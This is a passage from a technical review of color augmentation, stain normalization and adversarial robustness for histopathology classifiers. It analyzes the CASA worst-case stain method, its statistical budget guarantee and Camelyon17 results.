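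Hua and Zhou's comparison also leaves out an important option, combining jitter with normalization. In the normalization runs, they replaced the jitter, so their result matches the left-hand side of the 2019 comparison better than the right. It supports jitter over normalization when only one is used.

On 1,264 real slide images from 150 patients at other institutions, the network trained with jitter reached an AUC of only 58.0% (standard deviation 8.3 points). Hua and Zhou attribute this mainly to the images' higher magnification, which no color method could correct. They report no normalization result on these images, so how the methods rank on real outside slides remains unknown.

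### Using jittered pairs

Ordinary jitter trains the network only to classify each recolored patch correctly. Hua and Zhou also tried a loss that penalizes the network when it gives two jittered versions of the same patch different features or scores. When they tested the parts of their method separately, this penalty alone raised the AUC from 89.6% to 91.2%, though the standard deviations were about 2.5 points.

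*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for such penalties. Suppose a classifier minimizes its training loss and gives the same prediction for any two images that share the content that determines the label. Then it also minimizes the loss at a new site, provided that the label-determining content at that site already occurs in the training data.

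This guarantee is stronger than Gao and colleagues' average, but it also has a stricter requirement. The prediction must stay the same under every irrelevant change, including focus and compression, while stain jitter produces pairs that differ only in color. A developer with time to test the penalty can reasonably add it to jitter, but the evidence so far is too limited to make it the default.

### When normalization comes out ahead

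Some disagreements about normalization come from the choice of baseline. In the 2019 comparison, Macenko's method reached a mean AUC of 0.867, well above the 0.672 for untreated images but below the 0.949 for light jitter. An experiment without color augmentation can therefore find a large, real benefit from normalization that a developer who already uses jitter won't see.

Normalization also beats jitter directly in some cases. On the colorectal patches from Heidelberg, the seven best of Tellez and colleagues' 38 combinations all used a classical normalizer together with hue, saturation or HED changes. The best two, both with the lookup table, reached an AUC of 0.945. Light HED jitter alone reached 0.895, behind 20 other combinations.

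A likely explanation is that the Heidelberg colors lay too far from Radboud's for light jitter to cover. Strong jitter without normalization scored higher there, at 0.920, and normalization could have brought the two sets of colors closer together before the jitter. Tellez and colleagues do not discuss this result, and the set contains only about 4,000 patches, so other differences may have contributed.

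In Shen and colleagues' colorectal test, described earlier, normalization to a fixed target also outperformed light HED jitter, but strong jitter did even worse than light jitter. This suggests that color helped distinguish the tissue types and that jitter made it a less reliable cue, which is the opposite of the problem at Heidelberg. Normalization can therefore outperform light jitter for different reasons, and a developer can distinguish between them by checking whether stronger jitter helps or hurts.

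The choice also depends on whether slides from the new laboratory are available. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes training images with unlabeled images from the test site. The method uses a Fourier transform to separate an image's amplitudes, which carry much of its overall style, from its phases, which carry its layout. It moves the training image's amplitudes toward those of the other image, keeps the training image's phases, and then blends in some of the other image's pixels.

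They report better results than with stain jitter, and a gain of 4.9 points on Camelyon17 over earlier general-purpose methods. The test hospital is not unseen in this setup, so the result isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues' 90.5%. Blending pixels is also risky for tumor detection, because the unlabeled patch may contain tumor while the mixed image keeps the label "normal".

### A decision rule for training from scratch

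For a classifier that starts from random values and will face an unseen laboratory, the evidence supports the following order of decisions.

1. Start with HED jitter at 0.05 and no normalization. Add flips, rotations and moderate changes of brightness, contrast and blur. This was the best combination in 2019, when all training slides came from one laboratory.
2. If the training slides come from several laboratories, hold out each laboratory in turn and compare strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Use several random starts, because a single run can be misleading by ten points or more. With only one laboratory, keep the starting value unless measured stain differences suggest a wider range.
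3. Test normalization as an addition to jitter, never as a replacement. Estimate the stain vectors once per slide. With Macenko's method or a lookup table, include strong jitter in the test, since both did better with it in 2019.
4. Keep normalization only if it improves the held-out laboratories by more than the variation between random starts, and doesn't fail badly at any one of them. If the results are tied, leave it out to save processing time.
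5. Make an exception when the amount of stain is itself the answer. Hua and Zhou give the scoring of antibody stains as an example. Training a network to ignore stain strength would remove what it is supposed to measure.

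## Finding and training on the worst-case stain perturbation

Random jitter produces many recolorings that the classifier already handles well. Worst-case training searches for the recoloring that the current classifier handles worst and trains on it. Hong applies this idea to the stain family in a method called Calibrated Adversarial Stain Augmentation (CASA).

### The min-max problem

Let $W$ be the stain matrix of a patch and $h$ its concentrations. The search may add $\delta_W$ to the stain vectors and multiply the two concentrations by $1+\delta_h$. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, training solves

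$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\Big(f_\theta\big(I_0\,e^{-(W_i+\delta_W)\,(h_i\odot(1+\delta_h))}\big),\,y_i\Big)$$

The inner step keeps the classifier fixed and searches for the change in stain vectors and concentrations that raises the loss most. The outer step keeps that recoloring fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on it. The two steps alternate for every batch of patches because the worst recoloring changes as the classifier does. Hong estimates the perturbation budget from the training images.

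In the outer step, the program treats the recoloring as a constant, although the recoloring depends on the weights. This is correct if the search has found a single true maximum, because a tiny change in the weights then changes the maximum loss by the same amount as it changes the loss at that recoloring. If the search stopped somewhere else, the update may not reduce the loss at the worst recoloring.

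The search often pushes the two classes in opposite directions. If a classifier treats dark nuclei as a sign of tumor, adding hematoxylin raises its loss on a normal patch, and removing hematoxylin raises its loss on a tumor patch. The earlier patches had 99th percentiles of 2.0 for tumor and 1.2 for normal tissue. With a budget of 25%, the search moves both to 1.5, so darkness no longer distinguishes them. Random jitter over the same range would still leave the tumor patch darker on average. Worst-case training therefore discourages the use of color more strongly than random jitter does, whether the color is a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

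### The gradient of a stain change

To find the direction in which the loss rises, the program needs to know how each pixel responds to each parameter. In channel $c$, the recolored pixel is

$$I_c = I_0\exp\Big(-\sum_k W_{ck}\,h_k\,(1+\delta_k)\Big)$$

where $k$ is the dye. The derivative of an exponential is the exponential itself times the derivative of the exponent, so

$$\frac{\partial I_c}{\partial \delta_k} = -I_c\,W_{ck}\,h_k$$

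For hematoxylin in the example pixel (129, 77, 181), with $h_H = 1$, this gives

$$-129\times 0.65\approx -84,\qquad -77\times 0.70\approx -54,\qquad -181\times 0.29\approx -52$$

For eosin, the red, green and blue values change by about −4, −38 and −10 per unit of $\delta$, where one unit doubles the dye. At the corresponding rate for hematoxylin, 5% more dye should lower the red value by about 4, and the exact formula lowers it from 129 to 124. The straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes. At 30% it gives (103, 61, 165), while the exact color is (106, 63, 166), so the program recomputes the gradient after every step.

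At the starting point, the derivative of intensity with respect to an entry of the stain matrix is $\partial I_c/\partial W_{ck} = -I_c h_k$. Only the part of a change that alters the stain vector's direction matters, because lengthening the vector has the same effect as adding dye. The table compares small changes to the example pixel.

| Change | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more hematoxylin | −0.84 | −0.54 | −0.52 |
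| 1% more eosin | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| Hematoxylin vector turned 1° towards eosin | +1.53 | −0.95 | +0.57 |

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, gives the effect of every pixel value on the loss. Multiplying these effects by the derivatives above and adding them up over all pixels $j$ and channels gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_k} = -\sum_j\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial I_{jc}}\,I_{jc}\,W_{ck}\,h_{jk}$$

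A Camelyon17-WILDS patch has 9,216 pixels, or 27,648 pixel values. Their contributions are summed into six numbers, two for the stain concentrations and four for the directions of the stain vectors. Bare glass contributes nothing because its stain concentrations are zero.

Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 for each unit that the example pixel's red value falls, and doesn't depend on its green or blue values. The pixel then adds 0.84 to the hematoxylin gradient and 0.04 to the eosin gradient. If most pixels in the patch behave like this, the search will mainly add hematoxylin.

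### Projected gradient ascent

The search, known as projected gradient descent (PGD) even when it climbs, goes as follows.

1. Estimate the stain matrix and the concentrations, and treat them as constants from here on.
2. Start with no change, or at a random point within the budget.
3. Recolor the patch, run the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate to the pixels and add up the gradients of the six parameters.
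5. Move the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Bring any parameter that has left the budget back to its edge.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, then rebuild the image with the final parameters and train on it.

Hong uses five ascent steps. Clipping alone keeps the concentrations within the budget. With a budget of 0.3, for example, a multiplier of 1.37 is clipped to 1.30.

The stain vectors need more care. All vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, and those within a set angle of the starting vector form a cap on it. After a step, the program rescales the vector to length 1 and measures its angle from the starting vector $w$. If the angle exceeds the limit $\tau$, the program replaces the vector with

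$$w' = \cos(\tau)\,w + \sin(\tau)\,u$$

where $u$ has length 1, is perpendicular to $w$ and points in the direction of the move. Suppose the limit is 5° and a step has turned the hematoxylin vector 8° towards eosin, to (0.55, 0.79, 0.26). The projection brings it back to (0.59, 0.76, 0.27), and the example pixel becomes (137, 73, 184).

The step size matters because the number of steps is small. With a budget of 0.5 and steps of 0.05, five steps from the center reach only 0.25, half the budget. Angles and concentrations also need separate step sizes, since they have different units. Hong gives neither the step sizes nor the starting point.

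Other details of CASA are open to interpretation. Hong clamps the intermediate values of $\delta_h$ at −1. Because the budget is below 1, this clamp would be unnecessary if every step ended within the budget, which suggests that CASA applies the concentration budget only at the end. Hong also describes the scaling of concentrations as "element-wise". This probably means one multiplier per dye, because a separate multiplier for every pixel would allow changes that no staining process could produce.

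CASA computes the stain decomposition once per batch of 32 patches. If that means one matrix for the whole batch, the matrix mixes stains from up to three hospitals. Computing a separate matrix for each slide before training would avoid this.

Hong's formula also omits the off-plane remainder, which contains pigment and noise. Unless the software restores it, the classifier trains on images without the remainder but is then used on real slides that have it. Schoenpflug and colleagues similarly shrink the remainder to a hundredth of its size when they simulate stainings. A developer can instead add it back, unchanged, to the new optical density.

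### Checking the maximum, and what the search costs

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. For example, a classifier may fail on both very dark and very pale versions of a patch, and the ascent will move towards whichever failure the slope at the starting point leads to. Because there are only six parameters, the developer can check the result by brute force.

A simple grid uses nine directions for each stain vector (the starting one and eight around the edge of its cap) and three values for each multiplier, which gives 9 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 729 recolorings of a patch. Trying them all on 300 patches takes 218,700 forward passes, fewer than one epoch over the Camelyon17-WILDS training set. If the grid often finds a higher loss than the ascent did, the ascent needs larger steps, more steps or several starting points. If it doesn't, there may still be a higher loss between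 the grid points, but also testing random draws from the budget makes missing it less likely.

This check works because there are so few parameters. Suppose the loss rises linearly with each parameter and all parameters matter equally. With six parameters, one random draw in a hundred achieves more than half of the largest possible increase. That threshold falls to about 0.8% with 27,648 independent pixel values, so random search gives almost no information about the worst pixel noise.

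Hong reports no such check. CASA may therefore have trained on recolorings that were bad but not the worst possible, though training on them could still be useful.

Each ascent step takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, and the weight update takes another pair. Training with five ascent steps therefore takes six pairs, compared with one for ordinary training. The total computation is closer to four times that of ordinary training, because the ascent steps don't need gradients for the weights, which are about half the work of a backward pass.

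With roughly the same amount of computation, a developer could try ten random recolorings of each patch and train on the worst. Hong's comparison doesn't include this option, so it can't show whether following the gradient is better than picking the worst of several random draws.

### Attacks that change each pixel

Most research on adversarial images in pathology studies a different kind of perturbation, in which each pixel value can change independently by up to a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The search also uses projected gradient ascent, but it has thousands of parameters and doesn't model the dye.

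Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a ResNet-18 that detected tumor in breast tissue with an AUC of 0.96. Every attack succeeded, even when no pixel value could change by more than 0.5, the smallest change that can alter a stored value after rounding. They also computed a single noise pattern from the training images. Adding it to new tumor patches made the network misclassify 319 of the 376 it had originally classified correctly. A pathologist viewed the original and altered versions of 20 tumor patches twice each. The pathologist recognized tumor in 17 of the originals in one viewing and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the altered patches both times.

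Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested whether training on attacked images helps. Their classifiers distinguished three types of kidney cancer and were tested on slides from a hospital outside the training data. They compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, a newer network that divides the image into small squares and learns how they relate. The table shows the AUC under PGD attacks of increasing strength.

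| Network | No attack | $\varepsilon$ = 0.00025 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.00075 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, trained on attacked images | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, trained on attacked images | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

If $\varepsilon$ is on the usual 0-to-1 scale, the strongest of these attacks changes a pixel by less than 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would probably round the change away, so an attacker would have to alter the image inside the software.

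Training on attacked images worked well against the same attack, but Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that it requires "precise knowledge" of the attack. For the ResNet, this training cut the success rate of the strongest PGD attack in the table from 50% to 7%. Against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding noise, the success rate did not fall at any of three settings, and at one it rose from 56% to 76%. BiT, another convolutional network, did gain some protection against AdvDrop, so training against one kind of change can protect against another, but developers can't rely on this.

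The large pretrained encoders have the same weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the encoder UNI2-h to compute one fixed noise pattern, then added it to images of nine tissue types. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12%, about chance level. The same pattern reduced accuracy with Virchow2, which was not used to compute it, from 97% to 26%. In *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark of such encoders, a much weaker attack lowered the average scores of 17 models by 4.0 to 8.3 points. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (2025) attacks models that classify whole slides and finds that the number of altered patches matters more than the size of the alteration.

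### Why pixel robustness and stain robustness are separate

Foote and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails under tiny perturbations may be unsafe even if nobody attacks it, because compression, rescanning and staining all make small changes to slides. That is a good reason to investigate such a classifier. But a pixel attack picks the worst of an enormous number of noise patterns, and a scanner has no tendency to produce that pattern.

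A rough calculation shows how little robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to stain changes imply about each other. Suppose every pixel in a 96 by 96 patch looks like the example pixel, and changing any pixel value by 1 changes the loss by the same small amount $m$, up or down. A pixel attack that can change each value by at most 1 can move every value in the harmful direction, so it raises the loss by $27{,}648\,m$. Adding 30% hematoxylin changes the three channels by about 25, 16 and 16, but it must change every pixel the same way.

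| Effect of a darker pixel value on the loss | Pixel attack, limit 1 | 30% more hematoxylin |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down at random across the patch | 27,648 $m$ | typically about 3,200 $m$, up or down |
| Always up | 27,648 $m$ | about 525,000 $m$ |

In the top row, the classifier is sensitive to fine patterns. The effects of the stain change mostly cancel out, and the invisible pixel attack does over eight times as much harm. In the bottom row, the classifier relies on overall darkness, and the stain change does 19 times as much harm as the pixel attack. Training against pixel noise of this size doesn't prepare a classifier for a stain change, which lies far outside the noise budget. Training against stain changes leaves almost all noise patterns untested.

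The experiments fit this, although none was designed to test it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues normalized all their images with Macenko's method, and the pixel attacks still worked. Phikon-v2 lost 4.4 points under the weak attack in *THUNDER*, less than most encoders. But when Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders to withstand differences in scanner and staining, Phikon-v2 had the largest relative gain in robustness, 72%, which suggests that it was initially quite sensitive to those differences.

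*Hierarchical Self-supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 54% against attackers with full access to the network. Its images come from OpenSRH, a collection of brain tissue images made with a laser method that needs no dye, so the gain isn't evidence of robustness to H&E stain.

### Other attacks that change color

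Few other attacks search the space of stain changes. Schoenpflug and colleagues recolor test images to four simulated staining conditions and report the range of AUC, which is close to a small grid search. But they apply each condition to all the slides, whereas a worst-case search picks the most harmful recoloring for each patch. They also use the recolorings only for testing.

The Adversarial Watermark–Stain Shift attack was among those tested on CAMELYON17 slides with two ResNets and two transformer-based networks. Distortions that resemble clinical artifacts consistently lowered performance, most of all for the transformers. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found the reverse ranking under pixel noise, which is another sign that the two kinds of robustness differ. But the name Watermark–Stain Shift suggests that the attack also adds a watermark, in which case its effect can't be attributed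 to color alone.

Some attacks change color without simulating a stain. *Color-optimized one-pixel attack against digital pathology images* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, 2021) optimizes the color of a single pixel. AdvST, a general method for ordinary images, searches for harmful changes in hue, saturation, contrast and sharpness. In Hong's comparison, it did worse than training without augmentation. This suggests that a worst-case search can hurt performance when the perturbation family poorly matches real slides, though a badly chosen budget could have the same effect.

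### Networks that hide the stain

"Adversarial" training also commonly refers to methods that change the features a network learns and leave the image unchanged. *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images* (2017) adds a second branch to the classifier and trains it to identify which slide a patch came from. The shared layers learn features that help the tumor branch and make the slide branch fail. If they succeed, the features no longer contain information about the slide's particular staining.

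Marini, Atzori and colleagues (2022), in *H&E-adversarial network*, replaced the slide or hospital with the stain itself. They argue that one hospital can produce several stains, and two hospitals can produce the same one. Their second branch predicts the six entries of the patch's stain matrix, as estimated by Macenko's method:

$$\min_{\text{features, classifier}}\ \max_{\text{stain branch}}\ \big[\ell_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{stain}}\big]$$

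Training updates the stain branch to lower its own error $\ell_{\text{stain}}$. It reverses the branch's gradient before passing it to the shared layers, so their updates push that error up. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of this push. This is also a min-max problem, but it doesn't require generating worst-case images or choosing a budget for stain changes.

Marini and colleagues trained each network ten times and tested it on datasets from sources not used in training. They measured agreement with the pathologists' labels with the kappa statistic, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

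| Method | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| No color method | 0.424 | 0.052 |
| Macenko normalization | 0.492 | 0.271 |
| Brightness, hue and saturation jitter | 0.488 | 0.418 |
| Stain jitter | 0.498 | 0.312 |
| Hiding the source of the patch | 0.497 | 0.390 |
| Hiding the stain matrix | 0.532 | 0.474 |

Hiding the stain matrix ranked first on both tissues. However, all the methods were tuned on images from the training sources, and this tuning can't show whether a jitter range is too narrow for images from other laboratories.

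Even if the method hides the stain matrix, the features can still reveal how dark the staining is, because the matrix describes the dyes' colors but not their amounts. Macenko's estimate for a single patch also depends on the tissue in it, as the example with hardly any nuclei showed, so features that hide the estimate may have to hide some of the tissue as well.

Too strong a penalty can be harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) tests this on kidney patches with four different stains, which a network could tell apart almost perfectly. A strong adversarial penalty made the stain harder to recognize, as intended, but also made the network less certain about the disease. The differences within H&E are much smaller, so the same harm is possible there but may not occur.

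A developer can both hide the stain and recolor the images. Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Stain Invariance of CNNs for Segmentation*, attach the stain branch to the early layers, where they expect most of the style information to be, and report that adding stain augmentation improves the results further.

### Generative adversarial networks

StainGAN, HistAuGAN and G-SAN are called "adversarial" because their generators train against a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. This training does not use the tumor classifier's loss. Wagner and colleagues recolor half of the classifier's training images with HistAuGAN and choose the recolorings at random, so their method is random augmentation even though the generator was trained adversarially.

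A developer could turn such a generator into a worst-case method by running gradient ascent on the eight numbers that set the appearance. But some of HistAuGAN's random recolorings already made patches unusable for diagnosis, and a search for high loss would tend to find more of these, because the classifier is likely to mislabel a patch that no longer shows the tumor. The stain formula is safer to search because it doesn't redraw or move nuclei, although a large enough perturbation budget can still make them too faint to see.

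## Setting the size of the worst-case perturbation, and the result on an unseen hospital

Random jitter rarely draws the extremes of its range, but a worst-case search moves directly toward them, so its budget must be set more carefully. Tellez and colleagues chose their jitter ranges by eye. In the short, single-author preprint that introduced CASA in May 2026, Hong objects to such arbitrary settings and instead calculates the budget from training images. Hong also claims that this budget has a coverage guarantee for unseen hospitals.

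### From 1,000 images to two budgets

Hong measures how much stain vectors and stain concentrations vary across 1,000 training images, then uses these measurements to bound the angle by which a stain vector deviates and the relative change in the amount of dye. The bounds are meant to contain the deviations of at least 95% of a wider population.

The obvious choice would be the 95th percentile of the 1,000 measurements. But a sample can contain too few extreme images by chance, and its 95th percentile would then be too low. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits this error. Write $F(t)$ for the share of the population with a deviation of at most $t$, and $F_n(t)$ for the same share among $n$ sampled images. Then

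$$P\Big(\sup_t\,|F_n(t)-F(t)| > \varepsilon\Big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Hong accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, which leaves 2.5% for each of the two quantities. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(80)}{2000}} = 0.047$$

The share of the sample within a given deviation may therefore overstate the share of the population by up to 4.7 percentage points. To be safe, Hong uses the deviation that contains 99.7% of the sample instead of 95%. This gives a budget of 20.2° for the stain vectors and 0.987 for the concentrations, so the search may multiply a dye's concentration by a factor from 0.013 to 1.987.

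The 99.7% point of 1,000 measurements is the fourth-largest value, so a few unusual images determine each budget. This choice is more cautious than the guarantee requires, because the DKW inequality bounds the error at every percentile at once and Hong needs the bound at only one. On average, 50 of 1,000 independent images lie above the population's 95th percentile, and at least 37 do with a probability of 97.5%, so the 37th-largest value would give the same guarantee with a smaller budget.

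### Which hospitals the guarantee covers

The DKW inequality requires independent draws from the population that the budget is supposed to cover. Hong's 1,000 images come from three hospitals and at most 30 slides. Images from one hospital share dyes, a staining routine and usually a scanner, so they reveal little about how much hospitals differ. If Hong drew the images at random from the training set, the guarantee holds for the rest of the training set, but not for new hospitals.

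The same formula shows what happens when slides or hospitals count as the independent draws.

| Independent draws | Number | Error term $\varepsilon$ | Share of the sample that the budget must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1,000 | 0.047 | 99.7% |
| Training slides | 30 | 0.27 | 122% |
| Training hospitals | 3 | 0.85 | 180% |
| Hospitals needed | 877 | 0.05 | 100% |

The formula gives no finite budget for 30 slides or three hospitals, because the budget would have to contain more than 100% of the sample. With 877 hospitals, the budget would be the largest deviation among them.

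Even a modest resemblance between images from the same hospital makes them much less informative about other hospitals. Suppose differences between hospitals account for only a tenth of the variance in a stain measurement. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 1,000 images from three hospitals estimate the average over all hospitals about as precisely as 29 independent images would. Adding more images from the same three hospitals can't raise that number above 30.

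The linear model of Gao and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion about classifier error. When augmentation randomizes only the misleading differences, the upper limit on the extra error at new hospitals falls roughly as $\log D/D$, where $D$ is the number of training hospitals. The limit doesn't depend on the number of images.

A bound designed for a single percentile would need far fewer than 877 hospitals. The largest deviation among $n$ hospitals falls below the population's 95th percentile only if all $n$ deviations do, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. This probability drops below 2.5% at 72 hospitals, so 72 are enough to cover 95% of the population with 97.5% confidence. Li and colleagues trained G-SAN on slides from about 200 laboratories, which would also be enough if those laboratories resembled random draws. With only three hospitals, we can say with the same confidence only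 that the largest deviation covers at least 29% of the population.

Even a correct calculation of this kind wouldn't apply to hospital 2, which Koh and colleagues chose for testing because it looked the most distinctive. A guarantee for 95% of randomly drawn hospitals allows the other 5% to fall outside the budget, and a hospital chosen for being the most unusual is more likely than a random one to be among them.

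The guarantee also treats angle and concentration separately. If 95% of images are within each budget, as few as 90% may be within both. Guaranteeing 95% for both together would mean covering 97.5% for each, and the DKW formula would then require 3,506 independent images. If hematoxylin and eosin each need their own angle and concentration limits, there are four quantities instead of two, and the error term for 1,000 images rises to 0.0504. That is just over the 0.05 available, so the formula again gives no finite budget. Hong could avoid this by taking the larger of the two dyes' deviations in each image.

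Covering a hospital's stain colors also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will be accurate there. A budget that allowed every possible color would cover every hospital, but a classifier couldn't learn anything useful from images recolored that much. Hong's calculation doesn't show that the classifier is correct for every recoloring within the budget, or that a new hospital differs only in stain.

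### Whether the label survives

Worst-case training keeps the original label on every recolored patch, so the tumor must still be recognizable after the largest permitted change. The table shows the effect of such changes on the example pixel, which has a hematoxylin concentration of 1.0 and an eosin concentration of 0.5.

| Change at the limit of the budget | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|
| None | 129, 77, 181 |
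| 98.7% less hematoxylin | 244, 154, 240 |
| 98.7% less of both dyes | 253, 251, 254 |
| 98.7% more of both dyes | 65, 24, 128 |
| Hematoxylin vector turned 20.2° towards eosin | 169, 63, 196 |
| Hematoxylin vector turned 20.2° away from eosin | 106, 103, 173 |

Removing 98.7% of the hematoxylin makes nuclei almost invisible. Tissue with as much eosin as the example pixel but no hematoxylin has the color (246, 155, 241). A nucleus with the example pixel's color has a red value 117 lower than this tissue before the removal, but only 2 lower afterwards. Saving the changed patch as an ordinary image file would erase most of the texture inside the nucleus. Removing both dyes turns the whole patch nearly white.

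The search will tend to make this change to tumor patches if the classifier relies on dark nuclei. The classifier then has to label a patch "tumor" although hardly any tumor is visible, which could teach it to label pale, empty-looking tissue as tumor.

Real slides vary much less in this direction. The clinical slides that Schoenpflug and colleagues measured had hematoxylin intensities from 0.57 to 3.10. For a slide with an intensity of 1.85, CASA's budget allows anything from 0.024 to 3.68. The upper limit is slightly above the darkest clinical slide, but the lower limit is less than a twentieth of the palest one. Reaching the palest slide from 1.85 takes a 69% reduction, which changes the example pixel to (201, 125, 221), a color that still makes a nucleus easy to see.

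The imbalance arises because the budget limits the relative change equally in both directions. Adding 98.7% almost doubles the dye, while removing 98.7% divides it by 77. If the budget comes from the absolute values of relative differences, a patch with twice the usual hematoxylin lets the search remove almost all the hematoxylin from other patches. Separate upper and lower limits would prevent this.

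A turn of 20.2° is also large compared with the angle between hematoxylin and eosin, which ranged from 5.1° to 23.6° on the clinical slides. On any slide where that angle is below 20.2°, the budget allows the search to swap the two colors, making nuclei pink and connective tissue blue-purple. Even the vectors that Ruifrok and Johnston measured on single-dye slides, which are about 39° apart, can meet if each turns up to 20.2° towards the other. Both dyes then have the same color, and the patch varies only in darkness.

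A pathologist might still recognize tumor after such a swap, because the shapes remain visible. The label would then be correct, but the classifier would learn to handle a color scheme that no laboratory uses. Removing the hematoxylin is more harmful because it also hides the shapes.

Errors in stain estimation may explain why the budgets are so wide. In the earlier example of a patch with hardly any nuclei, Macenko's estimate is 33° from the true hematoxylin vector, although the staining has not changed. If Hong estimated the vectors patch by patch, a few such failures among 1,000 images could produce the entire 20.2° budget. A patch of fat or connective tissue could also have almost no hematoxylin simply because it has almost no nuclei. Measuring whole slides instead of patches would remove most of these errors.

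However, CASA may not use its full budget. The search starts from no change and takes five ascent steps, so it can reach the limit only if each step is at least 0.2 for the concentrations and 4° for the vectors. Hong doesn't give the step sizes. CASA's high test accuracy also suggests that ruined patches were too rare to spoil training. But if the search usually stopped well short of the limit, that accuracy is weak evidence that 20.2° and 0.987 are good budgets.

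### Results on hospital 2

Hong compares ten methods on Camelyon17-WILDS, with five runs each. The table gives the average accuracy for eight of them.

| Method | Accuracy on hospital 2 |
|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6% |
| Strong HED jitter | 88.4 ± 7.3% |
| RandStainNA | 85.2 ± 6.7% |
| Light HED jitter | 80.4 ± 6.6% |
| Macenko normalization | 78.0% |
| Adversarial method of Zhong et al. | 64.8% |
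| Ordinary training | 63.9 ± 11.3% |
| AdvST | 56.4% |

CASA makes 83% fewer errors than ordinary training and almost 50% fewer than strong jitter. It also has the highest worst-group accuracy of the ten methods, at 84.9 ± 0.9%, compared with 57.6% for RandStainNA. If the groups are slides, CASA still mislabels about one patch in seven on the hardest slide.

The lead over ordinary training is far too large to be explained by the random starts alone, but the lead over strong jitter is less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.5-point difference runs from about −3.5 to +14.5 points.

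A single bad run could explain much of this lead. For example, four jitter runs at 91.7% and one at 75.3% would give the reported 88.4 ± 7.3%, and CASA would be only about 2 points better than a typical jitter run. Avoiding the occasional bad run would still be useful, because a developer without labels from the new hospital can't tell which run is bad. CASA's smaller variation between runs is somewhat better supported than its higher average, though five runs are few for judging either.

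More runs would help settle the comparison with strong jitter on this hospital. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs, but if the true difference and the spreads are as reported, it would take about 15 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Repeated runs can't show how CASA would do at other hospitals. Koh and colleagues found that the same networks, with ordinary training, were 84.9% accurate on hospital 1 and 70.3% accurate on hospital 2. They warn that testing on a single new hospital may not be enough. Methods that cover a wide range of colors probably benefit more on hospital 2 than they would on a typical hospital, because hospital 2 looks so unusual.

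CASA's score is also not the highest reported on this benchmark. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published scores, lists 94.6% for a method called ContriMix and 95.4% for a self-supervised vision transformer, both dated 2024. These figures need checking against the original papers, because the page lists the vision transformer's classifier as DenseNet-121, a different kind of network.

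### General adversarial methods on stain differences

Neither of the general adversarial methods in Hong's comparison clearly helped. The method of Zhong et al. scored 0.9 points above ordinary training, which is well within the variation between runs. AdvST scored 7.5 points below ordinary training, but the average of the five ordinary runs is uncertain by about 5 points, so this is only weak evidence that AdvST does harm.

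Other methods designed without knowledge of stains have also failed on this hospital. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods, which use the training patches' hospital labels to make the classifier more robust. CORAL reached 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training. Gao and colleagues tried hiding the hospital from the network and got 64.5%, compared with 65.2% for ordinary training.

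AdvST may have done poorly because of the size of its changes or its settings on this dataset, rather than because an adversarial search works only in a space built from stains. AdvST can change hue and saturation, and the 2019 comparison found that random changes in hue and saturation worked about as well as random changes in stain. Running AdvST with several perturbation budgets would help to separate these explanations.

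### What could explain the lead over jitter

Unlike strong HED jitter, CASA changes the stain vectors directly, allows much larger changes, and trains on the worst change it finds. Hong's comparison has no version that samples at random from the same stain family with the same budget, so it can't show whether the search itself is useful.

The range of the perturbation may matter more than the search. In Hong's results, moving from light to strong jitter raised accuracy by 8 points without any search. A still wider random range might close the remaining gap of 5.5 points, which would be useful in practice because random sampling needs only about a quarter of the computation.

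The 8-point gain from stronger jitter is surprising because light jitter did slightly better in the 2019 comparison, including at Utrecht and LabPON, one of which is probably hospital 2.

| Training method in 2019 | AUC at Utrecht | AUC at LabPON |
|---|---|---|
| Light HED jitter | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| Strong HED jitter | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Strong HED jitter and Macenko normalization | 0.967 | 0.962 |

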